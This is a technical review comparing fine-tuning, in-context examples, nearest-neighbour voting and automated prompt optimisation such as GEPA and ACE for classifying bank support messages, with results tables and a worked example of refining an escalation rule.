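#### Costs and limits of the comparison

Running either method costs little. A search over questions cost a median of $1.66 and took 11 minutes, not counting the work of developing the search and writing the starting questions. LoRA took about an hour on one H100 data-centre GPU and used 56.4 GiB of memory at peak. All the experiments together cost at most $893 in model fees and took 198 GPU-hours. The labels are probably the larger expense. Including the validation sets, each task used between 876 and 1,500 labelled examples, so "500 labels" understates what the bank would have to collect.

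Šuppa and Kopčan picked the 24 papers by hand and deliberately included 15 likely hard cases, so the shares of successes and failures apply only to their sample. All the text was English, and they ran LoRA only once per task because three runs would have exceeded their computing budget. They developed the question search on eight of the 13 tasks, including the test data. They then ran the finished search on five more tasks chosen by a fixed rule, and it again closed a median of 72% of the gap.

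The published scores are an inconsistent basis for comparison. On the hate-speech posts, LoRA's 63.5 beats the published 60.0, but Nghiem and colleagues got that score with 57% of their data, and their model reached 67 with all of it. With one exception, the methods trained on 500 labels beat a published score only on test sets whose data or inputs Šuppa and Kopčan had rebuilt.

None of the 13 tasks had more than 19 labels, so the bank's 77 codes are outside the tested range. The only evidence on very large label sets comes from the five test sets with more than 300 labels, where the published trained methods scored 18 to 35 points higher than Jev. Many of those methods had more than 500 examples to learn from, so the results don't show that 500 would be enough for label sets that large.

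A system can also answer only the items it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. On three of 13 test sets, this let Jev match the published method's accuracy with a plain question while still answering between 41% and 87% of the items. On the three test sets of computer-attack techniques, no confidence threshold brought Jev up to the published method's accuracy.

### Some concepts leave little to learn

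How much fine-tuning helps depends on whether the dataset uses a concept in its everyday sense. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting with fine-tuning on three political scales: how negative a campaign advertisement is, how much fear of immigration a survey answer expresses, and how much a member of Congress is grandstanding. People had labelled which text in each pair showed more of the quality, and the paper scores models by their rank correlation with the human ordering, where 1 is perfect. The best prompts included five solved examples and ran on 2024 models with about 70 billion weights. The fine-tuned model was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with about 434 million weights.

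| Scale | Best prompt | Encoder, 500 pairs | Encoder, 2,000 pairs | Encoder, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity of an advertisement | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Models can already identify negative advertisements, so fine-tuning on even 6,760 labelled pairs did no better than a prompt. "Grandstanding" has a special definition in this research, roughly taking political positions instead of seeking information. On that task, fine-tuning on 500 pairs matched the best prompt, and adding more pairs kept improving the results. Jev, a 2026 model, reached only 0.70 on grandstanding without labels, so the gap between prompting and fine-tuning doesn't seem to be closing quickly.

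Human labels are sometimes worse than a prompted model's. Licht and colleagues took texts on immigration that a prompted model and human annotators had ranked very differently, and asked four new annotators, including two of the paper's authors, to compare them again. The new annotators agreed with the model in the vast majority of cases. A fine-tuned model that scores higher on such texts may partly be reproducing the original annotators' mistakes. This would keep the bank's labels consistent with its old records, which it may need, but could send messages to the wrong team.

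### When the model already has its own idea of the concept

A language model learns its own idea of hate and toxicity in training and applies it to any dataset. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how far a prompt can override that idea, using nine models released between 2023 and early 2025 and five main datasets of offensive messages from social media, game chat, news comments and forums. Some of these datasets flag only attacks on a person's identity, while another flags anything that spoils other players' enjoyment of a game.

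They first asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close its answer was in meaning to each dataset's definition. Models whose answers were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. After adjusting for differences in difficulty between datasets, the correlation across 54 pairs of model and dataset (with a sixth dataset added) was 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.62. This accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy, so the measure is a weak guide to choosing a model, but it needs no labelled data. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the messages were not associated with higher accuracy.

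Giving the models the correct definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the prompts that added instructions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of the errors they had made when given only the task's name. They corrected 20.8% of the errors they had made with more than 90% stated confidence. Some of these prompts deliberately supplied another dataset's definition, so the correction rates don't accurately measure how many errors a correct definition can fix.

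The models did respond to definitions. Narrow definitions borrowed from other datasets made them flag too few messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. But these shifts also introduce errors. With one borrowed definition, Mistral Small corrected 73.7% of its errors but got 21.0% of its previously correct answers wrong. For a model that starts at 78% accuracy, that means correcting about 16 messages in every hundred and misclassifying about 16 others. A definition seems to change how often a model labels messages toxic more easily than it changes which kinds of messages it labels toxic.

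Stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right, wrong or missing, so it didn't help detect wrong definitions. One borrowed definition scored higher than the correct one, 82.6% against 82.0%. To find the codes that a model misunderstands, a bank has to compare the model's answers with messages that staff have filed, because looking for low confidence won't identify them.

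Fine-tuning gets around a model's own idea of a concept but doesn't teach the model to follow definitions. When *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* swapped definitions between labels, fine-tuned models kept to the dataset's original labels more than models that hadn't been fine-tuned. So a bank that redefines a code after fine-tuning can't rely on a new description in the prompt to change how the model applies that code.

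### Learning how an environment responds

An AI agent that plays a text game or shops on a website benefits from predicting what each action will do. A model that makes such predictions is called a world model. As with labels, the mapping from situation and action to result may not be written down, and the only record of it is usually a log of past attempts.

Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your World Model*, compared fine-tuning a model on that log with example retrieval, which put the five most similar past steps in the context. They tested four open models in five environments: household tasks, text quests, a simulated online shop, negotiations, and a word game called Chameleon in which players try to expose the one who doesn't know a secret word. At each step the agent proposed five actions, the world model predicted each result, and the agent chose the action whose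 predicted result it rated highest. The score is the agent's reward as a share of what it earned with perfect predictions.

Fine-tuning beat retrieval in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and environment. In the online shop, Llama 3 8B scored 0.49 after fine-tuning and 0.24 with retrieval. The lead was smaller for a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.94 after fine-tuning, 0.92 with retrieval and 0.90 with no world model. In the Chameleon game, retrieval won with all four models. That may be because success there depends on how other players interpret a word, while a shop or a quest follows fixed rules that a model can learn in training. In 9 of the 20 combinations, at least one of the two methods did worse than a simple baseline, such as an untrained world model or no world model.

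The ranking of the methods depended on the amount of data. Ashok and colleagues varied the log from 10 to 2,560 recorded steps. In the text quests and the negotiations, retrieval came close to its best with 40 steps, then levelled off or got slightly worse. Fine-tuning earned almost no reward on the smallest logs, began to improve quickly at about 80 steps, and kept improving as the log grew. Fine-tuning did best when the agent had spent 75% of its time trying things out, while retrieval did best at 50%, perhaps because training benefits from unusual cases that only add noise to a search.

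Part of fine-tuning's lead came from poor retrieval, which often left the most helpful past step out of its top five results. Searching first for similar situations and then for similar actions nearly doubled the reward in the text quests, from 6.50 to 12.62. The best system fine-tuned the model on inputs that included retrieved steps. It did best in 17 of the 20 combinations and earned 77% of the reward available with perfect predictions, against 60% for the next best method.

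The threshold of 80 examples may not apply to filing messages, which is a different task. If the general pattern still holds, a bank that adds a new support code could start by retrieving the first few dozen messages that staff file under it, then train on the messages once there are many more.

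## Labelled examples in the prompt compared with training on them

Once a bank has a few thousand messages with their codes, it can train a model on them or put some of them in the prompt without changing the weights. Experiments have given conflicting results on which option makes better use of the labels. In one, 64 examples in the prompt beat training on 5,200, while in another, training on five examples beat prompting with five by more than 30 points.

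The bank could use many-shot prompts as well as few-shot ones, because customer messages are short enough that about 2,400 fit in 90,000 tokens. It could also retrieve the filed messages most similar to each new one and use them as examples, which is called nearest-example prompting below. Some systems instead condense the examples into a short cheat sheet.

### What a model can take from an example

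Messages labelled with their codes show a model the form of the answer, which codes exist, and which messages belong under each code. Researchers test which of these matter by corrupting the examples.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave small open models eight examples with either correct labels or systematically switched ones, such as "positive" on every bad review. Averaged over eight tasks, correct examples raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.5% to 79.3%, and switched ones lowered it to 52.8%. But when the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, the model scored 40.6% with no examples, 78.4% with correct ones and 71.6% with switched ones. Switched labels can't have taught the right link between input and answer, so most of the gain from correct examples on this task probably came from seeing the form of the task.

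On film reviews, the switched examples left the model close to a coin flip, so it neither kept the ordinary meanings nor learned the reversed ones. (The paper's headline figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, adds nothing to this. It counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.)

Examples also affect which answers a model considers. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six small models on four tasks. When every example had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less, even if the label was sensible. When the examples had nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words they had seen. A prompt that shows only 5 of the bank's 77 codes could therefore steer a model away from the other 72.

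Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, studied the link between examples and their labels, using web and Twitter posts that promote illegal goods and services. Removing the labels from 32 examples made Mistral 7B do worse than with no examples, and the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from 8% to 42%. Replacing "benign" and "illicit" with "A" and "B", or swapping the two words, lowered performance when the prompt held fewer than 16 examples but made little difference at about 32. With 13 categories, arbitrary labels never did as well as meaningful ones. A bank that files messages under codes like "K-31" should therefore show the model a descriptive name instead.

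### Reassigning the definitions

Normally the label's name, its written definition and the examples all point to the same answer, so a high score doesn't show which of them the model used. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, published in November 2026, separates them by moving every definition in a codebook to a different label. If the definition of a rally is moved to "march", a model that follows the codebook will label a report of a rally "march", while one that relies on the familiar name will label it "rally".

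The audit used three sets of political texts that people had labelled: news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. Mistral 7B labelled 1,000 texts from each set under ten different rearrangements, with no examples in the prompt:

| Texts | Labels in the codebook | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Gave no valid label |
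|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Political violence | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Random labels would match the new definition about 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, so the model hardly followed the definitions. In a smaller check with 200 texts per set and one rearrangement, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definitions 24.5% of the time on both protests and violence, and never on manifestos. It kept the original label for 45% to 57% of the texts.

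Few real codebooks call a rally a march, so the result doesn't show that sensible definitions are useless. When paired with their proper names, the definitions raised Mistral's weighted F1 on the violence reports from 0.449 to 0.548. (Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives common categories more weight.) They made no reliable difference on the other two sets.

The audit then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, separately for each dataset, on 4,710 to 20,978 labelled texts. Under the reassigned definitions, agreement with the original labels rose for all six model-dataset pairs, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the new definitions fell by 3 to 4 points on protests for both models, rose by 2 points for Llama on manifestos, and otherwise barely changed. All six fine-tuned models also scored higher with the codebook in its normal order.

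So a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't mean that a model applies the codebook better. The training labels follow the original definitions, and a model can predict them without reading those definitions.

### Voting among the nearest examples

The audit also tested nearest-example prompting, with 8 examples for each manifesto sentence, 10 for each protest report and 20 for each violence report. Its baseline was k-nearest-neighbour voting, which doesn't use a language model. This method finds the k labelled texts most similar to the new one and outputs their most common label. For example, if five of the eight labelled messages most similar to a new one are labelled "transfer pending", two "transfer not arrived" and one "fees", the method outputs "transfer pending".

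The test scores were as follows, with the codebook in every prompt:

| Texts and model | Codebook only | With random examples | With nearest examples | Vote, no language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, Mistral 7B | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| Manifestos, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.570 | 0.515 |
| Violence, Mistral 7B | 0.548 | 0.635 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Violence, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.704 | 0.732 | 0.806 | 0.760 |
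| Protests, Mistral 7B | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Protests, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.639 | 0.649 |

On manifestos, the nearest examples raised Mistral's score by 0.147. A vote among their labels beat the codebook alone by 0.111, or about 75% of that gain. On violence reports, the vote achieved 93% of the gain. Including the development data, the range is 74% to 93%. Most of Mistral's gain from the examples was therefore available from their labels alone.

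Those percentages apply only to Mistral. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B gives about 35% on manifestos and 55% on violence reports, because the larger model started with higher scores and improved more with the same examples.

A language model helps most when the neighbours disagree. When all the neighbours of a manifesto sentence had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%. When the top two labels were closest to a tie, the vote was right 28.9% of the time and Mistral 47.6%. A vote also can't output a label that none of the neighbours has, which is a serious limit for rare categories. Only 12% of the development reports labelled "demonstration" had a neighbour with that label.

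The audit could also have overstated the gain from retrieval. Many of the nearest manifesto sentences came from the same manifesto as the sentence to be labelled. When the search excluded them, Mistral's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483, which removed nearly half the gain. A bank should likewise check that the filed messages it retrieves in a test don't come from the same customer conversation as the message being labelled.

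*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared a vote among the ten nearest labelled examples with a logistic regression and three language models given the same examples. It found that how well voting works depends on the task. All five methods scored 88% or 89% at sorting news by topic, but at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the vote scored 72% and GPT-4o mini scored 92%. Similar news stories usually have the same topic, while two similar sentences about a film can express opposite opinions. GPT-4o mini also scored 92% on the film reviews with a single example, so its accuracy there came mostly from its earlier training.

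### Changing the labels on the examples

Relabelling a model's retrieved neighbours changes its answers, as expected if it largely copies their labels. The audit kept the retrieved texts the same and gave every definition a new label. Mistral's score against the new mapping was about 0.02 when the examples kept their old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when they carried the new ones.

The audit also swapped the labels of just two categories in the examples. Of the texts that Llama 3.3 70B had previously assigned to either category, 69% to 89% switched to the other. Adding the original codebook to the prompt reduced this share to 9% on manifestos and 20% on protests, but only to 79% on violence reports, so definitions can protect a model from mislabelled examples, but not reliably.

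This lets the bank handle a change in its codes more cheaply than by retraining. If it redefines a code, it can update the definition and relabel the stored examples, and nearest-example prompting will then mostly use the new definition.

### Why the comparisons with fine-tuning disagree

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier comparisons for using different models or different numbers of examples for the two methods, or for stopping training after one to five passes through the data. Differences like these explain much of the conflict between their results.

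#### The size of the model

Training beat prompting most clearly in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025), which used five labelled film reviews either as examples in the prompt or as training data. Three versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, scored 48.5% to 53.5% with prompting and 82% to 87% after fine-tuning.

Guessing scores about 50% on this task, so the prompted models had learned nothing from the examples. This is strong evidence about GPT-2 but weak evidence about current models. The fine-tuned scores are surprisingly high for five examples. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on few examples is unstable, and Raja and Vats report one score per model, without showing how much it varies across different sets of five examples.

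#### The number of labels

With two possible labels, adding examples to the prompt soon stops helping. Wu and colleagues found that most models judging whether a post was illicit stopped improving after 16 to 32 randomly chosen examples. With 13 categories, scores were still rising at 128 examples. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task with two or three possible answers. A few examples representing each answer generally worked as well as a longer list, or better.

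The number of labels affects training even more. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, compared the two methods with Llama 3.1 8B on five datasets of short questions and requests. One of them, Banking77, contains customer questions to a bank under 77 labels, so it is close to the support desk's problem. They filled 90,000 tokens with labelled examples and trained a LoRA model on the same examples, then trained another on each dataset's full training set of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 examples. Accuracy was as follows:

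| Dataset | Labels | Examples per label in 90,000 tokens | All in the prompt | Best-matching 30% in the prompt | LoRA, same examples | LoRA, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (broad) | 6 | 525 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| TREC (fine) | 50 | 60 | 88% | 89% | 83% | 89% |
| NLU | 68 | 51 | 89% | 90% | 82% | 87% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 31 | 91% | 90% | 81% | 91% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 20 | 92% | 91% | 74% | 89% |

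LoRA's shortfall against the prompts grows steadily as the number of examples per label drops, from zero at 525 to 18 points at 20. With the full training sets, LoRA averaged about 90%, against 91% for the prompts. Five datasets are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the experiments with world models, in which retrieval did best with small logs and fine-tuning with large ones. It also fits the 24-paper replacement study, in which LoRA did well with several hundred labelled examples on tasks with no more than 19 labels.

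Many-shot prompting looks like the better starting point for a bank with 77 codes and about 30 filed messages per code. Prompting and training both reached 91% on Banking77, but training needed far more labelled messages.

#### The training set-up and the choice of examples

The number of examples per label can't explain prompting's largest win over training. Wu and colleagues had 400 labelled posts in each of 13 categories, and Mistral 7B still did better with 64 examples in the prompt than after LoRA training on all 5,200 posts. With only two labels, LoRA training on 4,480 posts did slightly better than putting 200 examples in the prompt, with an F1 of 0.952 against 0.943.

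One likely reason is the number of training passes. In the two-label experiments, Wu and colleagues trained for at most three passes, while Xiao and colleagues trained for about thirty. With 280 labelled posts, F1 rose from 0.717 after one pass to 0.747 after two and 0.854 after three, so the model was probably still undertrained. With 4,480 posts, F1 fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on the third pass. A developer who stops at a fixed number of passes can therefore get a misleading result, because that number may be too low or too high.

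The other reason is that each new post was given the labelled posts closest to it in meaning as examples. In the experiment with 13 categories, this beat random selection by a wide margin at every prompt size. But the search needs a large labelled pool to find good neighbours. The paper reports that prompting used 22 times fewer labels (200 against 4,480), but this compares the examples in one prompt with the whole training set. A system that picks a different 200 for every post may eventually use most of the pool. A vote among the labels of the 64 neighbours would help show how much of the result depends on the language model.

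The choice of examples matters less as the prompt grows. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave two Gemini models up to 200 examples. On question classification with 50 labels, the examples nearest to the input gave nearly all their benefit by the first 50, while randomly chosen ones still improved accuracy between 150 and 200. The nearest examples become less like the input as more are added. On the other three tasks, random examples came close to the nearest ones. A prompt with the 20 nearest examples and a larger fixed set matched or beat one with only the nearest examples.

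Spreading the examples evenly over the labels worked worse than picking the closest ones. On manifestos, Mistral scored 0.513 with two examples for each of the 49 labels (98 in all) and 0.551 with the 8 nearest examples overall.

The order of the examples matters most in short prompts. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the same eight examples, the F1 on the two-label task had a standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.006 for 64 examples. Mistral also favoured the label of the examples nearest the end of the prompt, so it is best to mix the labels.

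### Whether stronger models still gain from examples

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Krazius and colleagues compared prompting techniques on GPT-4o mini, a stronger 2024 model that is now long outdated. They tested it on six datasets of 200 questions each, covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and facts. Average accuracy was 74.5% with no examples, 77.8% with 200 fixed examples, 78.3% with the five of 300 examples nearest to each question, and about 74% with automatically optimised instructions.

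None of the differences the study tested was statistically significant, but it tested only the best configuration on each dataset against the second best, and these were often the same technique with a different number of examples. It tested examples against no examples on only one dataset, where the questions were about a passage already in the prompt and the model scored 90.0% with no examples and 89.5% with the nearest five. It did not run that test on arithmetic, where the model scored 54.5% with no examples and 66.0% with the nearest five. With 200 questions, that gap is about 2.4 standard errors even if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Picking the largest of many gaps after seeing the results exaggerates the effect, but these results don't rule out a real benefit.

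Examples can also make a strong model worse. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored an F1 of 0.907 on a classification task with no examples, 0.635 with two, and about 0.78 with five or eight. The suggested cause is that examples led the model to write longer answers, which made the label harder to pick out. If so, restricting the model to valid labels should help. In the November audit, doing this with the same model on protest reports raised the score with the codebook and nearest examples by 0.03 to 0.04.

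*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports how well models predicted which of two research ideas would do better. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 61.1% with no examples and 60.4% with three fixed examples. Models with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on thousands of labelled pairs, did better. Three examples is very few, though, and the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done with a few hundred.

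More recent models do learn from examples when the prompt contains something new to them. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can track positions on an invented map whose places are named after fruit. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% when it was given 32 solved examples and told to answer without explanation. GPT-4o mini gained nothing from extra examples on the film-review task, but it could already do that task. The bank's codes are more like the fruit map, because no model could have learned the staff's filing habits in its original training.

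## How rules are learned from data and written down as text

A model with hundreds of filed messages in its prompt has to infer the staff's habits again for every new customer. Rule learning infers them once, in advance, and saves them as text. Most systems do this in a loop. They run the model on labelled cases with its current instructions, show a language model the cases that went wrong, and ask it for better instructions. They keep the new version only if it scores higher on held-out cases, which are labelled cases not used to write it.

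### The prompt as the part that training changes

An ordinary machine-learning model is a function f(x; θ) of an input x, where θ is its weights. Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Verbalized Machine Learning*, kept the same formula but changed what θ stands for. Here f is a language model whose weights stay fixed, and θ is the text of its prompt. Nobody can shift a sentence slightly in the direction that lowers the error, so a second language model, the optimiser, writes each new version:

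θᵢ = f_opt(inputs, predictions, correct answers, θᵢ₋₁)

In one test, the researchers generated 100 points from y = 3x² + x + 2 with random noise and showed them to Llama 3 70B ten at a time. The starting prompt described the task only as predicting one number from another. After the first batch, the optimiser wrote the formula for a straight line. After the second, it switched to a quadratic formula, and after the third, the formula fitted the points closely. In a failed run, it chose a straight line and kept adjusting it for all the remaining steps.

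The method also worked on less artificial tasks, though only small ones. GPT-4o learned written criteria for pneumonia from 100 chest X-rays and then classified 74% of 100 new ones correctly. With solved examples in the prompt, it classified 48% correctly, which was no better than guessing because half the X-rays showed pneumonia. On arithmetic word problems that all followed one template, learned instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 80% to 98%. The first version of the instructions described the right reasoning and scored about 91%. Later versions included an instruction to check calculations.

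This early system had no held-out check, and each new text replaced the last whether or not it was better. When the task was to separate two groups of points, the first update found a perfect boundary, but the optimiser kept revising it and ended up with a very deep decision tree.

### Two rounds on the escalation rule

Suppose the bank uses 1,400 of its 2,000 recorded disputes to find errors, 300 to check edits and 300 for a final test. Of the 300 disputes used to check edits, 90 went to a specialist.

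The starting instruction is "Escalate serious disputes." The model gets five wrong in a sample of 20 from the 1,400 disputes. It fails to escalate three politely worded complaints about sums of 640, 910 and 1,200 euros, and two reports of small card payments that the customer had not made. A language model reads these five disputes with the correct decisions and proposes the rule "Escalate if the sum exceeds 500 euros or the customer reports a payment they did not make." This cuts the errors on the check disputes from 60 to 30, so the bank keeps it.

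In the second round, a new sample contains two needless escalations. Both customers had paid twice for something expensive, complained to the shop and got their money back. The language model suggests two possible exceptions. One exempts disputes in which the customer has already contacted the shop, and the other exempts those in which the shop has already refunded the payment. The check disputes give these results:

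| Instruction | Missed escalations | Needless escalations | Errors in 300 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Escalate serious disputes" | 45 | 15 | 60 | Start |
| Over 500 euros, or an unrecognised payment | 12 | 18 | 30 | Keep |
| The same, unless the customer has contacted the shop | 26 | 8 | 34 | Reject |
| The same, unless the shop has refunded the payment | 13 | 9 | 22 | Keep |

Both exceptions correct the two errors in the sample, but the bank learns only from the check that many customers with genuine disputes also contact the shop first. The bank should then measure the final rule on the 300 disputes it has not yet used, because a version that does best in several comparisons on the same check disputes probably owes some of its score there to luck. The bank may also want to count a missed escalation as worse than a needless one, which could change which edits it keeps.

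### GEPA: a pool of prompts

A search that always edits the best prompt so far can get stuck. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts instead. The system picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on a small batch of training cases and records everything the model wrote, including its reasoning and its calls to other software. A language model reads these records along with the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better than the old one on the same batch, it joins the pool, and the system scores it on a separate set of validation cases. When the budget runs out, the system returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation cases.

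To choose which prompt to edit next, the system finds the prompts that score highest on each validation case and picks among them in proportion to how many cases they lead. If one prompt leads on 120 disputes and another on 40, the system is three times as likely to pick the first. The bank's rejected exception would enter this pool because it fixed the sampled errors. The system could build on it later, but would not return it as the final answer while a better prompt existed.

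On four tasks where Qwen3 8B averaged 48.8 with its starting prompts, always editing the best prompt raised the average to 54.9, and using the pool raised it to 61.3.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which trains the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs of the model per task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The scores for Qwen3 8B were as follows:

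| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer: checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA: getting outside help without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
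| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Most of GEPA's lead comes from the two tasks that involve searching for documents. Reinforcement learning barely improved on the starting prompt in HotpotQA, so the comparison may partly reflect a weak training run. But GEPA also added useful guidance to the HotpotQA prompt, which originally contained only an instruction to produce a query. The learned prompt says that the second search should look for documents that the first one missed, and includes an example: if the first search found the population of one small parish and the question is about the whole region, search for the region. Training the weights did better on competition mathematics, where no equally obvious instruction was missing, although that test has only 30 problems.

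Prompts learned with the small Qwen model also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts that GEPA learned on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

#### Which errors the optimiser sees

GEPA draws its small batches at random. *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out that an edit based on a few errors may leave others unfixed or weaken something that worked, as the bank's rejected exception did. It replaces some of the random cases with ones chosen to expose the current prompt's weaknesses. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) describes a more targeted method for classification that finds the pairs of labels the model confuses and writes rules only for those pairs. For the support desk, one such pair might be the codes for "still pending" and "not arrived" transfers.

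*ESPO* (2026) organises the errors before prompting for edits. It averaged 74.67% over seven datasets, against 70.91% for GEPA. Both started from the same deliberately bad prompt, which scored 31.12%, so much of each gain came from repairing that prompt. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) also notes this pattern, and the next section discusses how far such gains depend on a poor start. On a task with tweets, ESPO's prompt scored 6.18 points higher than GEPA's and was shorter, at 774 characters against 1,279. GEPA's prompt contained redundant rules.

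### A playbook built from small edits

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, make the opposite complaint about GEPA, that it favours short, general instructions and leaves out details that a complicated job needs. They also found that asking a model to rewrite a long set of notes can make an agent less accurate. In one run of an earlier system, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

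Their own system, ACE, stores its lessons as a list of short items and never rewrites the whole text. Each item has an identifier and two counters for how often it helped or harmed. A language model acting as Generator attempts a task and marks which items were useful or misleading. A Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns those into a few new or changed items. Ordinary code then merges them into the list and removes near-duplicates. At the bank, the refund exception would be one item, so a bad edit to it could not erase the other items.

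The researchers tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, and on two tasks with financial reports. The average scores were as follows:

| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| As many solved examples as fit | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE without correct answers while learning | 57.2 | 77.1 |

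ACE still averaged 55.1 on AppWorld without the Reflector or the repeated passes through the training data, so most of the gain probably comes from itemised notes and small edits.

ACE worked almost as well on AppWorld without correct answers because a crash shows that a program has failed. A wrong label on a financial term gives no such signal. On the financial labelling task, ACE scored 78.3% when it learned from correct answers and 71.1% when it learned without them, about the same as a plain prompt (70.7%). When it learned without answers during the test, its score fell to 67.3%. A bank that let a model write escalation rules from its own unchecked decisions would risk a similar drop in accuracy.

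#### Long or short?

ESPO's results suggest that GEPA's prompts are too long, and ACE's suggest that they are too short. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, ran GEPA, ACE and plain lists of examples on five sets of data, including the financial labelling task above. They used only part of the data, and their scores on that task are lower than the ones above. The generating model was DeepSeek-V3.1 for the first four tasks and the smaller Qwen3 8B for the last:

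| Task (score out of 100) | Plain prompt | Solved examples | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling financial terms | 58.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Finding the ingredients for a molecule | 6.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| Naming a disease from its symptoms | 63.7 | 84.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Predicting a criminal charge | 36 | 57 | 69 | 65 |
| Spotting unsafe requests | 54 | 59 | 76 | 68 |

Neither GEPA nor ACE is always better. Raw examples beat both at naming diseases, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the test descriptions closely resembling the training ones. Nearest-example prompting also works well in such cases. The small model did better at spotting unsafe requests with GEPA's shorter prompts.

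In their own system, an agent revises the learning procedure as well as the rules. The system scored highest on all five tasks, and its learned text ranged from about 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. On financial terms, one of its 1,500-token texts scored 73%, while an ACE playbook of 79,000 tokens scored 70%. The researchers ran the rival methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but the variation between tasks does not depend on their system scoring highest.

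### Condensing examples into a cheat sheet

The simplest way to learn rules is to generate them once, without a loop. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, showed 100 or 150 solved examples to GPT-4.1 once and asked it to summarise the knowledge needed for the task. Each example included an explanation that the model had written. Later prompts contained only the summary and two examples to show the answer format.

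They tested this on eight difficult reasoning tasks:

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 fixed examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 examples retrieved for each question | 86.9% to 89.1% | 2,024 to 2,329 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet | 90.0% | 2,036 |

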